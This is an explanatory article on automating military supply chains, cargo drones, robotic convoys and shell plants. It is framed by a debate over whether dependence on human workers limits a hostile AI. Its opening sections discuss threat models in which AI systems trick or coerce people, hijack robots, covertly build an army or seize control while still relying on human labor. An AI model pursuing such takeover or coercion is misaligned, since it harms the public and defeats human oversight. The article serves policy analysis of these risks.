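# Automation of Military Logistics, Shipbuilding and Munitions Production

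## Military supply chains and the argument for keeping people in them

Military logistics is the work of making or buying what armed forces use, storing and repairing it, and moving it to the units that need it. Munitions production and shipbuilding provide the shells and ships. Over the past fifteen years, governments have begun paying for machines that do some of this work, including cargo drones, robotic welding cells, shell plants that need fewer workers, and small tracked vehicles that carry ammunition to trenches. The United States, China and Ukraine all run such programs.

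The usual reasons for automating military supply chains are that shipyards and munitions plants struggle to hire enough people, some of the work is dangerous, and a long war uses up supplies faster than peacetime factories replace them. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think an AI system that turned against humanity could not last long while it still needed human workers, and a few of them want laws that keep people in this kind of physical work for that reason. Judging their argument requires some knowledge of who does what along the supply chain.

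### The links of the chain

The chain begins with miners and refinery workers, who supply metals and chemicals, and foundry and machine-shop workers, who turn the metal into shell bodies, valves, gears and engine parts. Civilian firms do much of this work, and they may sell to car makers as well as arms makers.

Final assembly differs greatly between shells and ships. In the stage the munitions industry calls load, assemble and pack, workers fill a shell's metal body with explosive, check the filling for cracks and voids, finish the round and box it. The work is repetitive, which suits machines, and the danger of the explosive gives managers a second reason to move people away from it. Building a warship is more like construction work. Welders join steel plate into sections, pipefitters and electricians work in cramped compartments where each job differs a little from the last, and inspectors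 test the welds and systems before the navy accepts the ship.

Finished goods then go to depots, where warehouse staff receive, count, store and issue them. Inspectors check ageing ammunition, and mechanics strip and rebuild damaged vehicles. Repair is probably the hardest of these jobs to automate, because the mechanic does not know in advance what has broken.

Long-distance transport needs ship, air and train crews, truck drivers, and dockworkers to load and unload cargo. Much of a ship's crew is there more to keep watch and maintain the ship than to steer it, so automatic steering replaces only part of the crew.

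Last-mile resupply is the final leg, from a forward supply point to the unit that uses the goods. Soldiers drive the trucks, unload them, and often carry the boxes the rest of the way. Military planners use the term contested logistics when an enemy attacks the routes, depots and ships, and the last mile is usually closest to the attacks. It is also where armies have the strongest motive to use uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), which are wheeled or tracked machines with nobody aboard.

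A human chokepoint is a step in a physical process that stops if the people who do it stop. Every link above has some, but a stoppage affects military operations sooner at some than at others. If a shipyard's welders walk out, the ships already at sea keep sailing. If the workers who fill shells stop, the guns can keep firing until stocks run out. A front-line unit that gets no water or ammunition may be in trouble within days.

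Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do, whether it follows a fixed program, like a press that fills shells on a timer, or makes its own decisions. Autonomy means that a machine chooses its actions within limits people have set, as a truck does when it finds its way around a crater. Under remote operation, a person steers the machine from a distance. A soldier who drives a supply vehicle from a cellar five kilometers back avoids the worst of the danger, but the delivery still stops if he puts down the controller. A news report of a "robot delivery" may describe either autonomy or remote operation, but only autonomy removes the driver from the supply chain.

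### Self-sufficient AI and when it might arrive

The argument for human chokepoints comes from a debate about a system much larger than any army's supply chain. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) described a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, it would need robots to repair and eventually replace the power grid and the buildings. To grow, it would also need mines for high-purity quartz, plants to turn the quartz into silicon wafers and chips, and new data centers and power sources. Cotra's definition includes deployment, because an AI system with the skill to run power plants might struggle to build and place the robots in time if people were still running the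 plants on the day everyone died.

AI systems that killed everyone while they still depended on human labor would, as Cotra puts it, be "taking themselves down with us". She does not conclude that people are safe until that dependence ends, because AI systems could trick or coerce some people into building whatever was missing. They might also seize control of the world and keep it while still relying on human workers for key physical tasks.

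Military supply matters most for the second danger. An army that needs shell fillers, dockworkers and drivers cannot act for long if all of them oppose it. If it needed none of them, whoever or whatever commanded it could control by force a population that still mined the quartz and repaired the grid. AI systems could then command military force without being self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave a median estimate of 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

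Lee's reasons come largely from reporting on robots. Six years before the exchange, he watched Starship's sidewalk delivery robots at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee could not name a hardware breakthrough they still need, and he suspects that reliability problems, repairs, maintenance labor and thin margins have held them back. He argues that humanoid robots have further to go, because their hands cannot match human touch and because a machine whose elbow motor wears out after a week has no commercial use. Even after a good prototype exists, he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to build the 100 million to a billion robots needed to replace people. He also points to tacit knowledge, which workers have but manuals leave out. If everyone in the semiconductor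 industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

Cotra accepts that robot bodies may be a limit, but suspects that the larger one is their control software, which is improving quickly. She argues that companies will train AI systems on valuable tasks that require tacit knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that sufficiently general systems could relearn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. The blog essay *Silicon Leash* takes an intermediate position, arguing that the cost of chip plants, monopolies in chipmaking equipment, and tacit knowledge will tie AI to the human-run chip supply chain for at least 10 to 20 years.

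No existing test would settle this. One of Lee's reasons, that robots wear out too quickly, is weaker for military supply than for sidewalk delivery. A lunch delivery company cannot afford a robot that lasts a week, but an army may buy one if the alternative is losing a driver. Officers call equipment "attritable" if it is cheap enough that commanders accept losing it. Last-mile resupply could therefore be automated well before the civilian economy is. But an army that loses many robots depends more on the factory workers who build the replacements.

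Cotra and Lee also discussed how many people AI would need before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today. She worries about the number falling to thousands or hundreds, because a few coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough. They also considered people wearing cameras and earpieces doing physical work under an AI system's direction. Lee thought this possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he doubted people would put up with it and thought it would take tens of millions of them. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) forecasts AI-directed human labor as the first stage, before fully autonomous robot factories. A law requiring human workers in a shell plant would still allow this stage.

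Workers can also act as witnesses. In the comments on an essay in Understanding AI, Lee imagined a hostile AI that had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and wanted an army. It would need factory permits from officials who would want to meet the chief executive, and a large skilled workforce, some of whom would work out what they were building and report it. Another commenter countered that staff in an Amazon warehouse pick and pack items as the software directs, so a hijacked system could ship anything without their noticing. The warehouse example seems right for work of that kind, and it limits Lee's argument, because people at a step guard against misuse only if they can tell what the step is for. In a munitions plant, the permits are already in place and everyone knows what the product is, but the workers may not know who will fire it or at whom.

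### Proposals to require people by law

If dependence on people offers some protection, a legislature could try to preserve it. The proposals so far are mostly rough. One commenter on Lee's essay suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, partly to protect jobs and partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another thought it would be enough to require an on-site operator for every repair robot, with each operator running up to ten at once, and to let only officers control military robots. Someone who appears to be Lee replied in favor of preventing AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure.

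The blog essay *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross* proposes a fuller list of limits. AI would not have robot bodies or operate aircraft, ground vehicles or sea vehicles, including military ones, and people would keep full control even of fixed assembly-line robots. Applied to supply, these rules would forbid autonomous trucks and cargo ships but allow remotely driven UGVs, provided that a person actually did the driving.

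Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy research organization, come closest to proposing regulation. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, they worry that an enemy, or an AI system acting on its own, could hijack large numbers of civilian robots. One possible remedy they list is a ban on completely autonomous end-to-end operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the economic or social benefits cannot justify the risk. They also want people to monitor each hazardous operation at crucial points.

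An explosives line would fit that description. But the wording covers only operations with no people at any step, so a plant that kept one person at one step would fall outside the ban. Vermeer and colleagues do not say which points are crucial or how many people should stand at them, and they present their detailed rules for mobile robots as examples whose trade-offs need more work. Their proposals are also not aimed at armies. They set aside the threat of a hostile state building its own robots for war, and their proposed ban on weaponized, generally capable robots would cover civilian uses even if governments allowed military ones.

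Another approach is to keep people able to take over, however much machines do day to day. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, which starts from high-hazard settings such as chemical plants and healthcare, distinguishes real fallback from fallback that exists only in manuals. Real fallback means that set triggers make the AI hand back control, operators know who can shut it off, staff drill the manual procedure, and managers have watched them keep the plant safe without AI. The concern is a plant that people could not run for more than 72 hours after the AI drops out. Vermeer and colleagues see a similar problem after an attack, when the trained people who could restore services might be scarce because robots had taken over their work. Fallback of this kind preserves skills, but it gives workers no power to stop a machine that runs well without them.

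Some existing laws do require people at particular posts, for example aboard ships, but legislators wrote them with safety and jobs in mind.

### Rival states

The main objection to any such rule is that rival states would not follow it. A country that kept people in its shell plants while its enemy automated would risk running out of shells first. Vermeer and colleagues list related difficulties with robot bans in general. Governments would have to agree that a ban was necessary. Inspectors would have trouble checking compliance across large numbers of machines, and even honest manufacturers might design products that met the letter of a ban but defeated its purpose. Vermeer and colleagues also urge the United States to consider defending its robotics industry against Chinese dominance, which is hard to reconcile with any limit that one side adopts alone.

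The commenter who proposed the dexterity ban argued that most countries must be able to enforce such a rule against a few, so breaches must be easy to see. An inspector can tell more easily whether a robot has dexterous hands than whether it has a wireless link to the internet. The commenter added that if rogue nations built dexterous robots for war, the countries that kept the ban could defeat them with big, clumsy machines that are good at blowing things up but cannot maintain themselves. This last step is weak because it assumes that the side with less capable machines would win, against an opponent who may also produce more per worker.

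A treaty is the more serious reply. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the summary *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, the plan limits how fast anyone may deploy new computing power and robots, and governments auction permits for the limited capacity. If one side breaks the deal, the others can disable or destroy the large data centers before it gains a decisive lead. The plan rations robots but does not reserve any step in the supply chain for people. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan's case for verification is that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centers that states can declare, and that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Even so, the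 AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20 percent.

The verification argument probably does not carry over to military production. Data centers are few and huge, while robot arms are small and stand in plants that states have good reason to keep secret. A manager can also put a person beside a robot arm just for the inspection.

### Hours of labor and human chokepoints

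How much a state gives up by holding back depends on how much a rival gains by automating, and for that there is a simple formula. Let H be the hours of human labor that go into one product. Let p be the share of those hours in tasks that machines can partly do, and a the share of that work that the machines take over. The machines then save a fraction pa of the hours, and the remaining labor is

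H(1 − pa).

Where labor limits production, automating a fraction a of a task that takes up a share p of labor hours lets the same workforce produce 1/(1 − pa) times as much. If a ship section needs 100 hours of labor, half of them welding, and robots take over 80 percent of the welding, then pa = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The section now needs 60 hours, so the yard can build 100/60, or about 1.67, times as many. Robots that did all the welding would only double output, because the other 50 hours of work would remain.

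Real gains are likely to be smaller. Somebody has to program and repair the robots, and if that takes 10 hours per section, the total goes back up to 70 hours and the gain falls to about 1.43. Output may also be limited by something other than labor. In the Asterisk exchange, Lee was not sure that chip plants would run dramatically faster without their workers. A shell plant short of explosive would gain nothing from filling shells faster.

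The formula does not account for chokepoints. If machines take over 99 of the 100 hours and a worker spends the last hour clearing jams and replacing broken parts, production still stops when that worker stays home. A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, uses farming as a historical example. Tractors and harvesters have raised yields enormously since the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work tomorrow, the harvest would fall by 100 percent, just as it would have then. The post holds that every major sector of the economy would likewise produce nothing without human labor, and it uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines in a sector can first produce anything at all unaided. Lee expects a very long period before that point, in which specialized machines do 95 to 99 percent of a job and a person is hired for the rest.

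Requiring a human chokepoint by law can seem to sacrifice little output, because the chokepoint can take up so few hours. If a law reserved for a human inspector one of the 40 hours that the welding robots took over, the section would need 61 hours instead of 60, and the yard would lose about 1.6 percent of its output. A rival who skipped the inspector would gain very little. This answers the objection about rival states better than the clumsiness of robots does, but it has two gaps. First, some human steps put people in danger. A rule that put drivers back in supply trucks under fire would get some of them killed, and commanders would press for an exemption. Second, a worker whom the law requires but the machines do not need can stop production only while somebody enforces the law. Under a bad government or a hijacked control system, the jam-clearer could still stop the line, but the inspector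 might not be able to. A dexterity ban would keep the jam-clearer necessary, but it would reduce output far more than requiring an inspector would.

Labor hours still matter somewhat because they affect how many people have to cooperate. A plant that needs a thousand workers is harder to run by threats than one that needs five. This is Cotra's worry about small numbers, applied to a single plant.

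For any one program, it helps to ask which tasks the machines took over and whether they did so by automation, autonomy or remote operation. It also helps to ask what would stop, and how soon, if the remaining people stopped working, and whether the buyer removed people or filled vacancies. A yard with 100 posts and 70 workers that buys robots to do the work of the missing 30 has dismissed nobody, and the same 70 people can still stop the yard's work. If the law had reserved those 30 posts for people, they would have stayed empty.

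## 2011 to 2021: the first trials of uncrewed cargo delivery

The American military became interested in uncrewed supply because of roadside bombs. In Afghanistan, Marines drove food, water and ammunition to scattered outposts along a few narrow roads that the Taliban mined. One convoy of 30 vehicles took 54 hours to complete a supply run and lost three vehicles to bombs. *Business Case Analysis of Cargo Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Capability* (Peterson and Staley, 2011), a Naval Postgraduate School study, cites that run as an extreme case and estimates typical losses. It models a battalion of 627 Marines at five outposts who need about 385,000 pounds of supplies every three days. It assumes one attack every 808 miles and one death per 16 attacks. Supplying the battalion by road for a year would take about 70,000 miles of driving, which at those rates would mean about 87 attacks and five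 or six deaths.

In October 2008, the Marine Corps stated a need for a cargo drone that could deliver 6,000 pounds a day over a round trip of 150 nautical miles. Planners expected this to take two trucks and their six Marines off the road each day.

### K-MAX in Afghanistan

The Corps chose the K-MAX, a piloted helicopter that Kaman Aerospace had designed for logging. Lockheed Martin added controls that let it fly itself between satellite-navigation waypoints or take commands from the ground. According to *Robotic helicopter completes Afghanistan mission, back in US* (Lamothe, 2014), the two companies received $45.8 million for two aircraft and three ground control stations. A K-MAX made the first combat delivery on 17 December 2011, carrying about 3,500 pounds of food and supplies from Camp Dwyer to Combat Outpost Payne in an hour and a half.

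The Marines had planned a six-month trial but kept extending it until 2014. Defense One's *Marines’ trail-blazing unmanned helicopter returns home* (2014) gives totals of more than 1,950 sorties, about 2,150 flight hours and 4.5 million pounds of cargo. The average load was therefore about 2,300 pounds a sortie, while the helicopter could lift 6,000 pounds at sea level and somewhat less in Afghan heat and altitude.

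Seapower's *Marine Corps Sees Cargo UAVs as the Future of Logistics* gives a figure of 900 convoys saved, or 5,000 pounds per convoy, which is probably far too high. In Peterson and Staley's planning figures, even a medium-security convoy can carry 64,200 pounds, so 4.5 million pounds would fill only about 70 of them. Real convoys did not always travel full, which would raise the number, but some flights only lightened a convoy that went anyway. After the first delivery, the officer in charge, Major Kyle O'Connor, said the convoy now had three fewer pallets to carry (Boling 2011, *Unmanned helicopter makes first delivery for Marines in Afghanistan*).

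Measured against the model battalion, everything the K-MAX carried in two and a half years would have lasted about five weeks. This does not make the trial a failure, since the Marines also valued the aircraft for its speed and for the conditions it could fly in. Their debrief, in NAVAIR's *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system ‘reliable’*, records flights in rain and dust that kept other helicopters on the ground, and a time from hangar to takeoff of as little as 15 minutes. The first detachment found the K-MAX fully ready to fly 90 percent of the time. (NAVAIR is the Naval Air Systems Command, which ran the program.)

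### The people around an empty cockpit

Peterson and Staley list how many people each way of moving cargo needs:

| Carrier | Most cargo per trip (pounds) | People needed | People aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck convoy, medium security | 64,200 | 18 | 18 |
| Truck convoy, high security | 85,600 | 36 | 36 |
| CH-53E helicopter | 17,125 | 4 | 4 |
| K-MAX | 4,915 | 8 | 0 |
| A160T Hummingbird, Boeing's rival drone | 1,250 | 8 | 0 |

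The eight people for a K-MAX were an officer's representative to oversee the contract, two mission commanders and five enlisted operators. Planners therefore expected to take six Marines a day off the road but need eight to run the aircraft. If the two aircraft flew six sorties a night at the average load, they moved about 1,700 pounds per person, compared with about 3,600 pounds per Marine in a full medium-security convoy. The comparison is crude because neither count includes everyone who repaired the machines or handled the cargo. The K-MAX moved work from roads to bases, where people were less likely to be killed, but the trial gives no evidence that it saved labor.

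The K-MAX could fly without a pilot but needed one to start or stop its engine, and loading was not automated. Between flights a pilot climbed in, shut the helicopter down, refueled it, hooked up the next load and started it again, which took about 20 minutes. The detachment complained that it had no remote switch to turn the engine off. Once commanders let the aircraft hover while Marines attached the cargo, the turnaround fell to six or seven minutes, but the Marines had to work under the rotors. A Marine Corps photograph in Defense Update's *K-MAX Crashes on a Mission in Afghanistan* shows the landing-support team running toward the hovering helicopter to attach a load.

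People also did the maintenance. The Marines reported under two hours of maintenance per flight hour, and the manufacturers' figure in Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2012) was under one. If the Marines' figure held for the whole deployment and meant hours of labor, mechanics spent at most about 4,300 hours on the aircraft, or roughly two years' work for one person. The K-MAX could not have kept flying without its mechanics, but it needed fewer of them than one might expect. Many of the people running it were civilians. Seapower describes the aircraft as operated by contractors, so one company's employees could have grounded it by withdrawing.

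The importance of supervision became clear on 5 June 2013, when a K-MAX crashed while delivering about 2,000 pounds of rations. KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013) reported a spokesman's first account, that the aircraft had been flying to a programmed spot with no input from a pilot. UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan*, reprinted from the Washington Post, gives a fuller account from the investigation. The crew, a Marine lieutenant and Lockheed contractors working from a distant base, expected a headwind. The helicopter met a tailwind instead, and the load beneath it began to swing. The operators tried to turn the aircraft into the wind, but the swinging grew worse and brought it down on the landing zone. Nobody was hurt.

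Investigators called the crash preventable. They found that the software could not cope with the conditions, the operators stepped in too slowly, and Americans near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report and a warning. So the planners were right that an aircraft of this kind needed supervisors, but supervision helps little if the supervisors learn of trouble too late. In this case they could not see the load swinging, and the people who could see it could not control the aircraft.

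### Why the Marines never bought a fleet

Peterson and Staley had recommended making the K-MAX a program of record, the Pentagon's term for a purchase with continuing funding of its own in the budget. The Marines instead paid for the deployment largely from wartime funds, under an urgent request tied to Afghanistan. The aircraft came home in 2014 and went into storage. The Corps later assigned the two remaining aircraft to a test squadron, and they reached Yuma, Arizona, in May 2016.

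In April 2019 Lieutenant General Steven Rudder, the head of Marine aviation, told a House subcommittee that the Corps had tried to make the K-MAX a program of record but could not secure the money to fly it for testing and experiments. The subcommittee was discussing an unfunded request for $18 million. More than seven years after the first combat delivery, the Corps still owned only two of the aircraft. According to Cox (2019), Rudder told senators, also in April, that both were going back to Connecticut for new autonomous controls. He wanted a machine that would carry cargo to a programmed point at the push of a button and repeat the trip all day.

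The Marines gave money as the reason, but lift probably mattered too. Defence IQ's *Are Unmanned Aircraft Systems needed for logistics operations?* reports advocates' claim that 16 to 20 K-MAX aircraft could in theory resupply all of Afghanistan, then disputes it on grounds of lift and organization. The trial supports the doubt about lift. By May 2012, the most the two aircraft had carried in one day was 28,800 pounds. At that rate, it would take about nine aircraft to supply Peterson and Staley's one battalion, so 20 would supply just over two. The case for buying a fleet also became less urgent once the troops left Afghanistan. Enemy fire was another worry. The Marines mostly flew the K-MAX at night and kept it high to avoid small-arms fire, and an enemy with proper air defenses would be much harder to avoid.

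Other aircraft got less far. Like the K-MAX, Boeing's A160T Hummingbird met the demonstration requirement to deliver 2,500 pounds within six hours to a point 75 nautical miles away. Peterson and Staley give its capacity as 1,250 pounds per trip, so it would need at least two flights to do this. According to JustHelicopters, a crash in Belize in 2010 grounded the aircraft and Boeing's contract eventually lapsed, which left the K-MAX the winner by default. The Army tested an uncrewed version of its Black Hawk helicopter in November 2012 and May 2013, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Unmanned Hellos*. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research demonstrated the Autonomous Aerial Cargo Utility System, a package of sensors and software that could make an existing helicopter uncrewed. All of these aircraft were big enough to carry at least a pallet. The cargo drones that American forces have fielded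 or tested since 2022 include much smaller machines, and China's army has tried supply drones on the Tibetan plateau.

### Trucks that follow a leader

The Army responded to roadside bombs by taking drivers out of most of the trucks in a convoy. Soldiers drive the first truck, and a line of uncrewed trucks repeats its path. Each follower uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to keep its place behind the truck ahead. Commercial driver-assistance systems use similar sensors but rely on painted lanes, so the Army added software for dirt roads and open country. The crew in the first truck chooses the route, which is harder to automate than following another truck.

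*The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) describes the system. Johnson commanded the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, which had the equipment installed on its 60 heavy cargo trucks. A driver and a truck commander led four follower trucks. The plan for the 2030s was for three soldiers in an armored escort vehicle to lead nine. Military Times (2021) reported that nine followers were already usual, but Johnson's figure of four is safer to use.

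A yearlong demonstration began at Fort Polk in September 2020. The company trained as it normally would, while a field team collected data on how the Army's convoy doctrine and training would have to change, not on whether the trucks could survive an ambush or work when an enemy jams their signals. Military Times reports at least 2,000 uncrewed miles over several years, but it also describes soldiers riding along as the trucks drove themselves, so the figure does not establish how far they went with empty cabs. Lockheed Martin's earlier kit for military trucks had covered more than 55,000 miles in testing by November 2017, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Lockheed Martin Tests Autonomous System for Military Convoys* (2017). But that kit also offered warnings and assistance to ordinary drivers, so the total is weak evidence of driverless running.

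Five trucks would normally need ten soldiers, two in each. With one leader and four followers they need only two, so leader-follower takes far more people out of the cabs than the K-MAX took off the roads. Johnson and colleagues say that the Army's aim was to lose fewer people and move more cargo with truck companies of the same size, not to reduce the number of soldiers in them. The freed soldiers would crew escort vehicles, rest, or do other work at the base, and a fresh crew could take the same trucks out again as soon as they returned.

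The automated convoy that RAND thought the Army could use first would protect fewer soldiers than more heavily automated ones. RAND compared convoys with no soldiers in any truck, convoys with a crewed leader and empty followers, and "minimally manned" convoys, in which a soldier sits in the driver's seat of each follower and monitors the automated system. Minimally manned convoys would put 28 percent fewer soldiers at risk, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army could save lives with machine autonomy and unmanned ground vehicle (UGV)* (2020). RAND recommended them as a bridge to empty followers, which one of its researchers thought were still several years away on highways. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) also warned that pressure to protect soldiers might lead the Army to use automated trucks before it had solved their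 problems, including the risk of cyberattack.

Rules meant to keep people in supply work would affect these designs differently. A rule requiring a person in every truck would allow the minimally manned convoy, which has a soldier in each cab, but forbid the leader-follower one. A rule requiring a person in every convoy would allow both. In a leader-follower convoy, however, the two soldiers in the lead truck would be the only drivers who could stop all five trucks by refusing to drive.

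Loading got much less attention than driving. U.S. Army photographs from a joint trial with Britain at Camp Grayling, Michigan, in August 2019 show an uncrewed forklift moving cargo beside a leader-follower convoy, but not whether the forklift drove itself or a soldier steered it. At Fort Polk, the Army planned to automate only the driving.

### Fielding slips, then stops

In a 2018 caption, *FOLLOW THE LEADER* (DVIDS), the Army said semiautonomous trucks could reach units as early as summer 2019. By 2021 it planned to equip six truck companies in fiscal year 2023. In May 2023 the Army told Breaking Defense that it was closing the program and returning the trucks to their ordinary, driver-only state (*Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions*, 2023). Robotic Research, which made the autonomy kits, said it had received $53.1 million for the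 final 60 months.

The Army had decided to stop developing its own system and look for commercial ones through a competition run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology firms. It did not cite a technical fault as the reason. An official at the unit, speaking about a related project, said the private sector had transformed uncrewed ground vehicles over the previous two decades. Commercial progress is a plausible explanation for the Army's decision, but safety testing had also dragged on, and in 2021 the Fort Polk company's next major software version was still going through it.

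Competitors would have to convert up to six trucks within a year of winning a contract and 50 or more within 30 months. The Army wanted their kits to handle convoys, drive between waypoints as the K-MAX had flown, and allow remote driving.

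## 2022 to 2026: the shell shortage and automated munitions plants

The Army was still testing its convoy trucks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States soon had a supply problem that better trucks could not solve, because it was not making enough ammunition. Ukrainian gunners were firing about 8,000 American howitzer shells a day, according to White (2026), in *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million*, while American plants made about 14,000 a month, less than two days' supply.

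These were 155mm shells, the caliber that howitzers across NATO use. The Army aimed to raise production to 100,000 a month by October 2025, partly by building plants with more robots and fewer workers. Between the invasion and September 2025 it spent $4.5 billion on 155mm production, according to Vandiver (2026). In March 2026 it was making 36,000 shells a month.

### From steel bar to finished round

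Making a shell takes two kinds of plant. A metal-parts plant turns steel into an empty body, and a load, assemble and pack plant fills it.

The Scranton Army Ammunition Plant in Pennsylvania, which General Dynamics runs for the Army in century-old brick buildings, makes empty shell bodies. Workers cut 2,000-pound steel bars into blocks called billets and heat them, and a conveyor carries them to three presses. In *Press Process at Scranton Army Ammunition Plant*, Whipple (2024) describes how the first press pierces the billet, the second extrudes it and the third draws it into a tube about 30 inches long. Once the tube has cooled, lathes cut it to shape. A heater then brings the tip to 1,500 degrees, another press forms the nose, and furnaces and an oil bath harden the steel. A band of softer metal near the base grips the grooves in the gun barrel and makes the shell spin.

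At the filling plant, workers melt TNT and pour it into the body. TNT shrinks as it sets and can leave cracks or voids that might set the shell off inside the gun, so the plant has to control the cooling and inspect the result. Workers then fit a lifting plug in the nose, cover the band and pack the shells. The standard M795 shell weighs 103 pounds, according to *Artillery*, a page from American Ordnance, which runs the Army's filling plant in Iowa.

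Machines did much of the heavy work long before 2022. The U.S. Army's *Scranton, PA-More than Just "The Electric City"*, from about 2011 or earlier, describes a robot that turns a glowing tube upside down over a water jet to wash off scale, then drops it through an opening in the floor onto a conveyor. An inspector below periodically measures a part with calipers and records the result. Filling plants had long used machines that pour explosive into many shells at once. People still set up and repaired the machines and checked their output. TIME found teams at Scranton working around the clock to keep the grinders, lathes and furnaces running. A new plant could therefore save labor mainly by replacing people who tended and checked machines, which is harder than replacing people who lift hot steel.

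### Output against the target

The main public audit is *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of War (DoW, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). According to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026), the audit found that monthly production rose from 14,000 to 36,000 rounds by March 2026. In June, a former Army official told reporters that the country was still not close to 100,000 a month.

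In April 2025, Army officials said that production had quadrupled from about 15,000 shells a month, which would put it near 60,000 (Stars and Stripes, 2025). That is consistent with the auditors' figure only if the Army was counting capacity or if output fell by more than a third in eleven months. The auditors' figure is safer to use because they had no program to defend.

Most of the gap lies in the metal-parts plants. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the audit's figures for each plant:

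| Metal-parts plant | Planned bodies a month | Bodies a month, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The March total is 10,000 higher than the number of finished rounds. The two Pennsylvania plants together made exactly 36,000, so the auditors' headline figure may leave out the Canadian bodies. Either way, the auditors identified metal parts as the limiting factor, according to Army Times (2026).

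Extra shifts probably account for much of the early growth. An Army general told Defense One (2025) that Scranton had gone from one shift to three and ran almost without stopping. ABC News' *Pennsylvania ammo plant boosts production of key artillery shell* reported that the plant had raised output by 50 percent while a $400 million modernization was still going on. But by March 2026 Scranton was making less than half of what the Army had planned, which the auditors blamed on problems upgrading its equipment.

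### Mesquite

The Army's most ambitious attempt at automated shell production was the Universal Artillery Projectile Lines plant in Mesquite, outside Dallas, which opened on 29 May 2024. The U.S. Army's *Army inaugurates Universal Artillery Projectile Lines facility* (2024) valued the contracts at $576 million and promised "high levels of automation". Three lines would each make 10,000 shell bodies a month, and workers could easily switch them between calibers from 60mm to 155mm. Robot arms would move steel blocks heated to 1,800 degrees in and out of the presses, and computer-controlled machines would cut the metal. Morris, citing a New York Times report, wrote that laser scanners would inspect the shells instead of people.

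By August 2026 the plant had not delivered one usable shell body. Cost estimates differ because they cover different things. The auditors put the Army's spending on establishing the plant at $469 million. The Army told ProPublica that the failure had cost $533 million (*Fiasco in the Factory*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Army Moves Ahead With Delay-Plagued General Dynamics Ammo Plant* (2026) valued the whole contract at $591 million.

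The problems began when General Dynamics proposed buying lines already available from Repkon, a Turkish company that had never held a Pentagon contract. Repkon's method, flow-forming, adds a step in which a fast-spinning machine squeezes and rolls the metal out. But Repkon had designed the lines for the M107, an older and simpler shell made of different steel, and had never used them to make the M795. American staff visited Turkey but did not see a complete line running, because Repkon said it had to protect its customers' privacy. Congress had loosened contracting rules to speed up the supply of weapons to Ukraine, and the Army accepted the plan, which it called "high-risk, high-reward", without considering competing proposals. It ordered three lines, although General Dynamics had proposed one.

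ProPublica interviewed 36 current and former employees of General Dynamics or the federal government, including 12 former workers at the plant. The flow-forming machine often cracked the steel. The presses needed regular blows from a sledgehammer and still misshaped nearly every shell. A machine meant to smooth the noses twisted some of them into swirls. Oil-soaked robot arms caught fire, hit other machines and dropped hunks of steel on the floor. Safety gates failed to stop the machines when a worker came near.

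General Dynamics said that this reporting "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances", but did not answer when ProPublica asked it to name the errors. Many of the witnesses spoke anonymously, and some may hold grudges, but the auditors established the central facts separately, finding no acceptable parts and tracing the failure to the adapted M107 equipment.

The robots were probably not the main cause. They delayed production, and a fire put one arm out of action for a week, but even a careful crew feeding the same presses would have produced cracked and misshapen shells. Mesquite is therefore poor evidence that shell-making is hard to automate. It does suggest how badly a highly automated plant can perform when its basic process is unproven.

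Between April 2024 and June 2025, General Dynamics missed six deadlines for the first article test, in which a plant shows that its product meets the specification. Breaking Defense's *Army ‘considering terminating’ General Dynamics’ oversight of new 155mm production lines* (2025) also reports that the company kept shipping equipment for the third line after the first line's equipment had failed to meet the contract's requirements. In June 2025 the Army threatened to end the contracts, and that August it stopped work on two of the three lines. It lifted the stop-work order on 3 April 2026.

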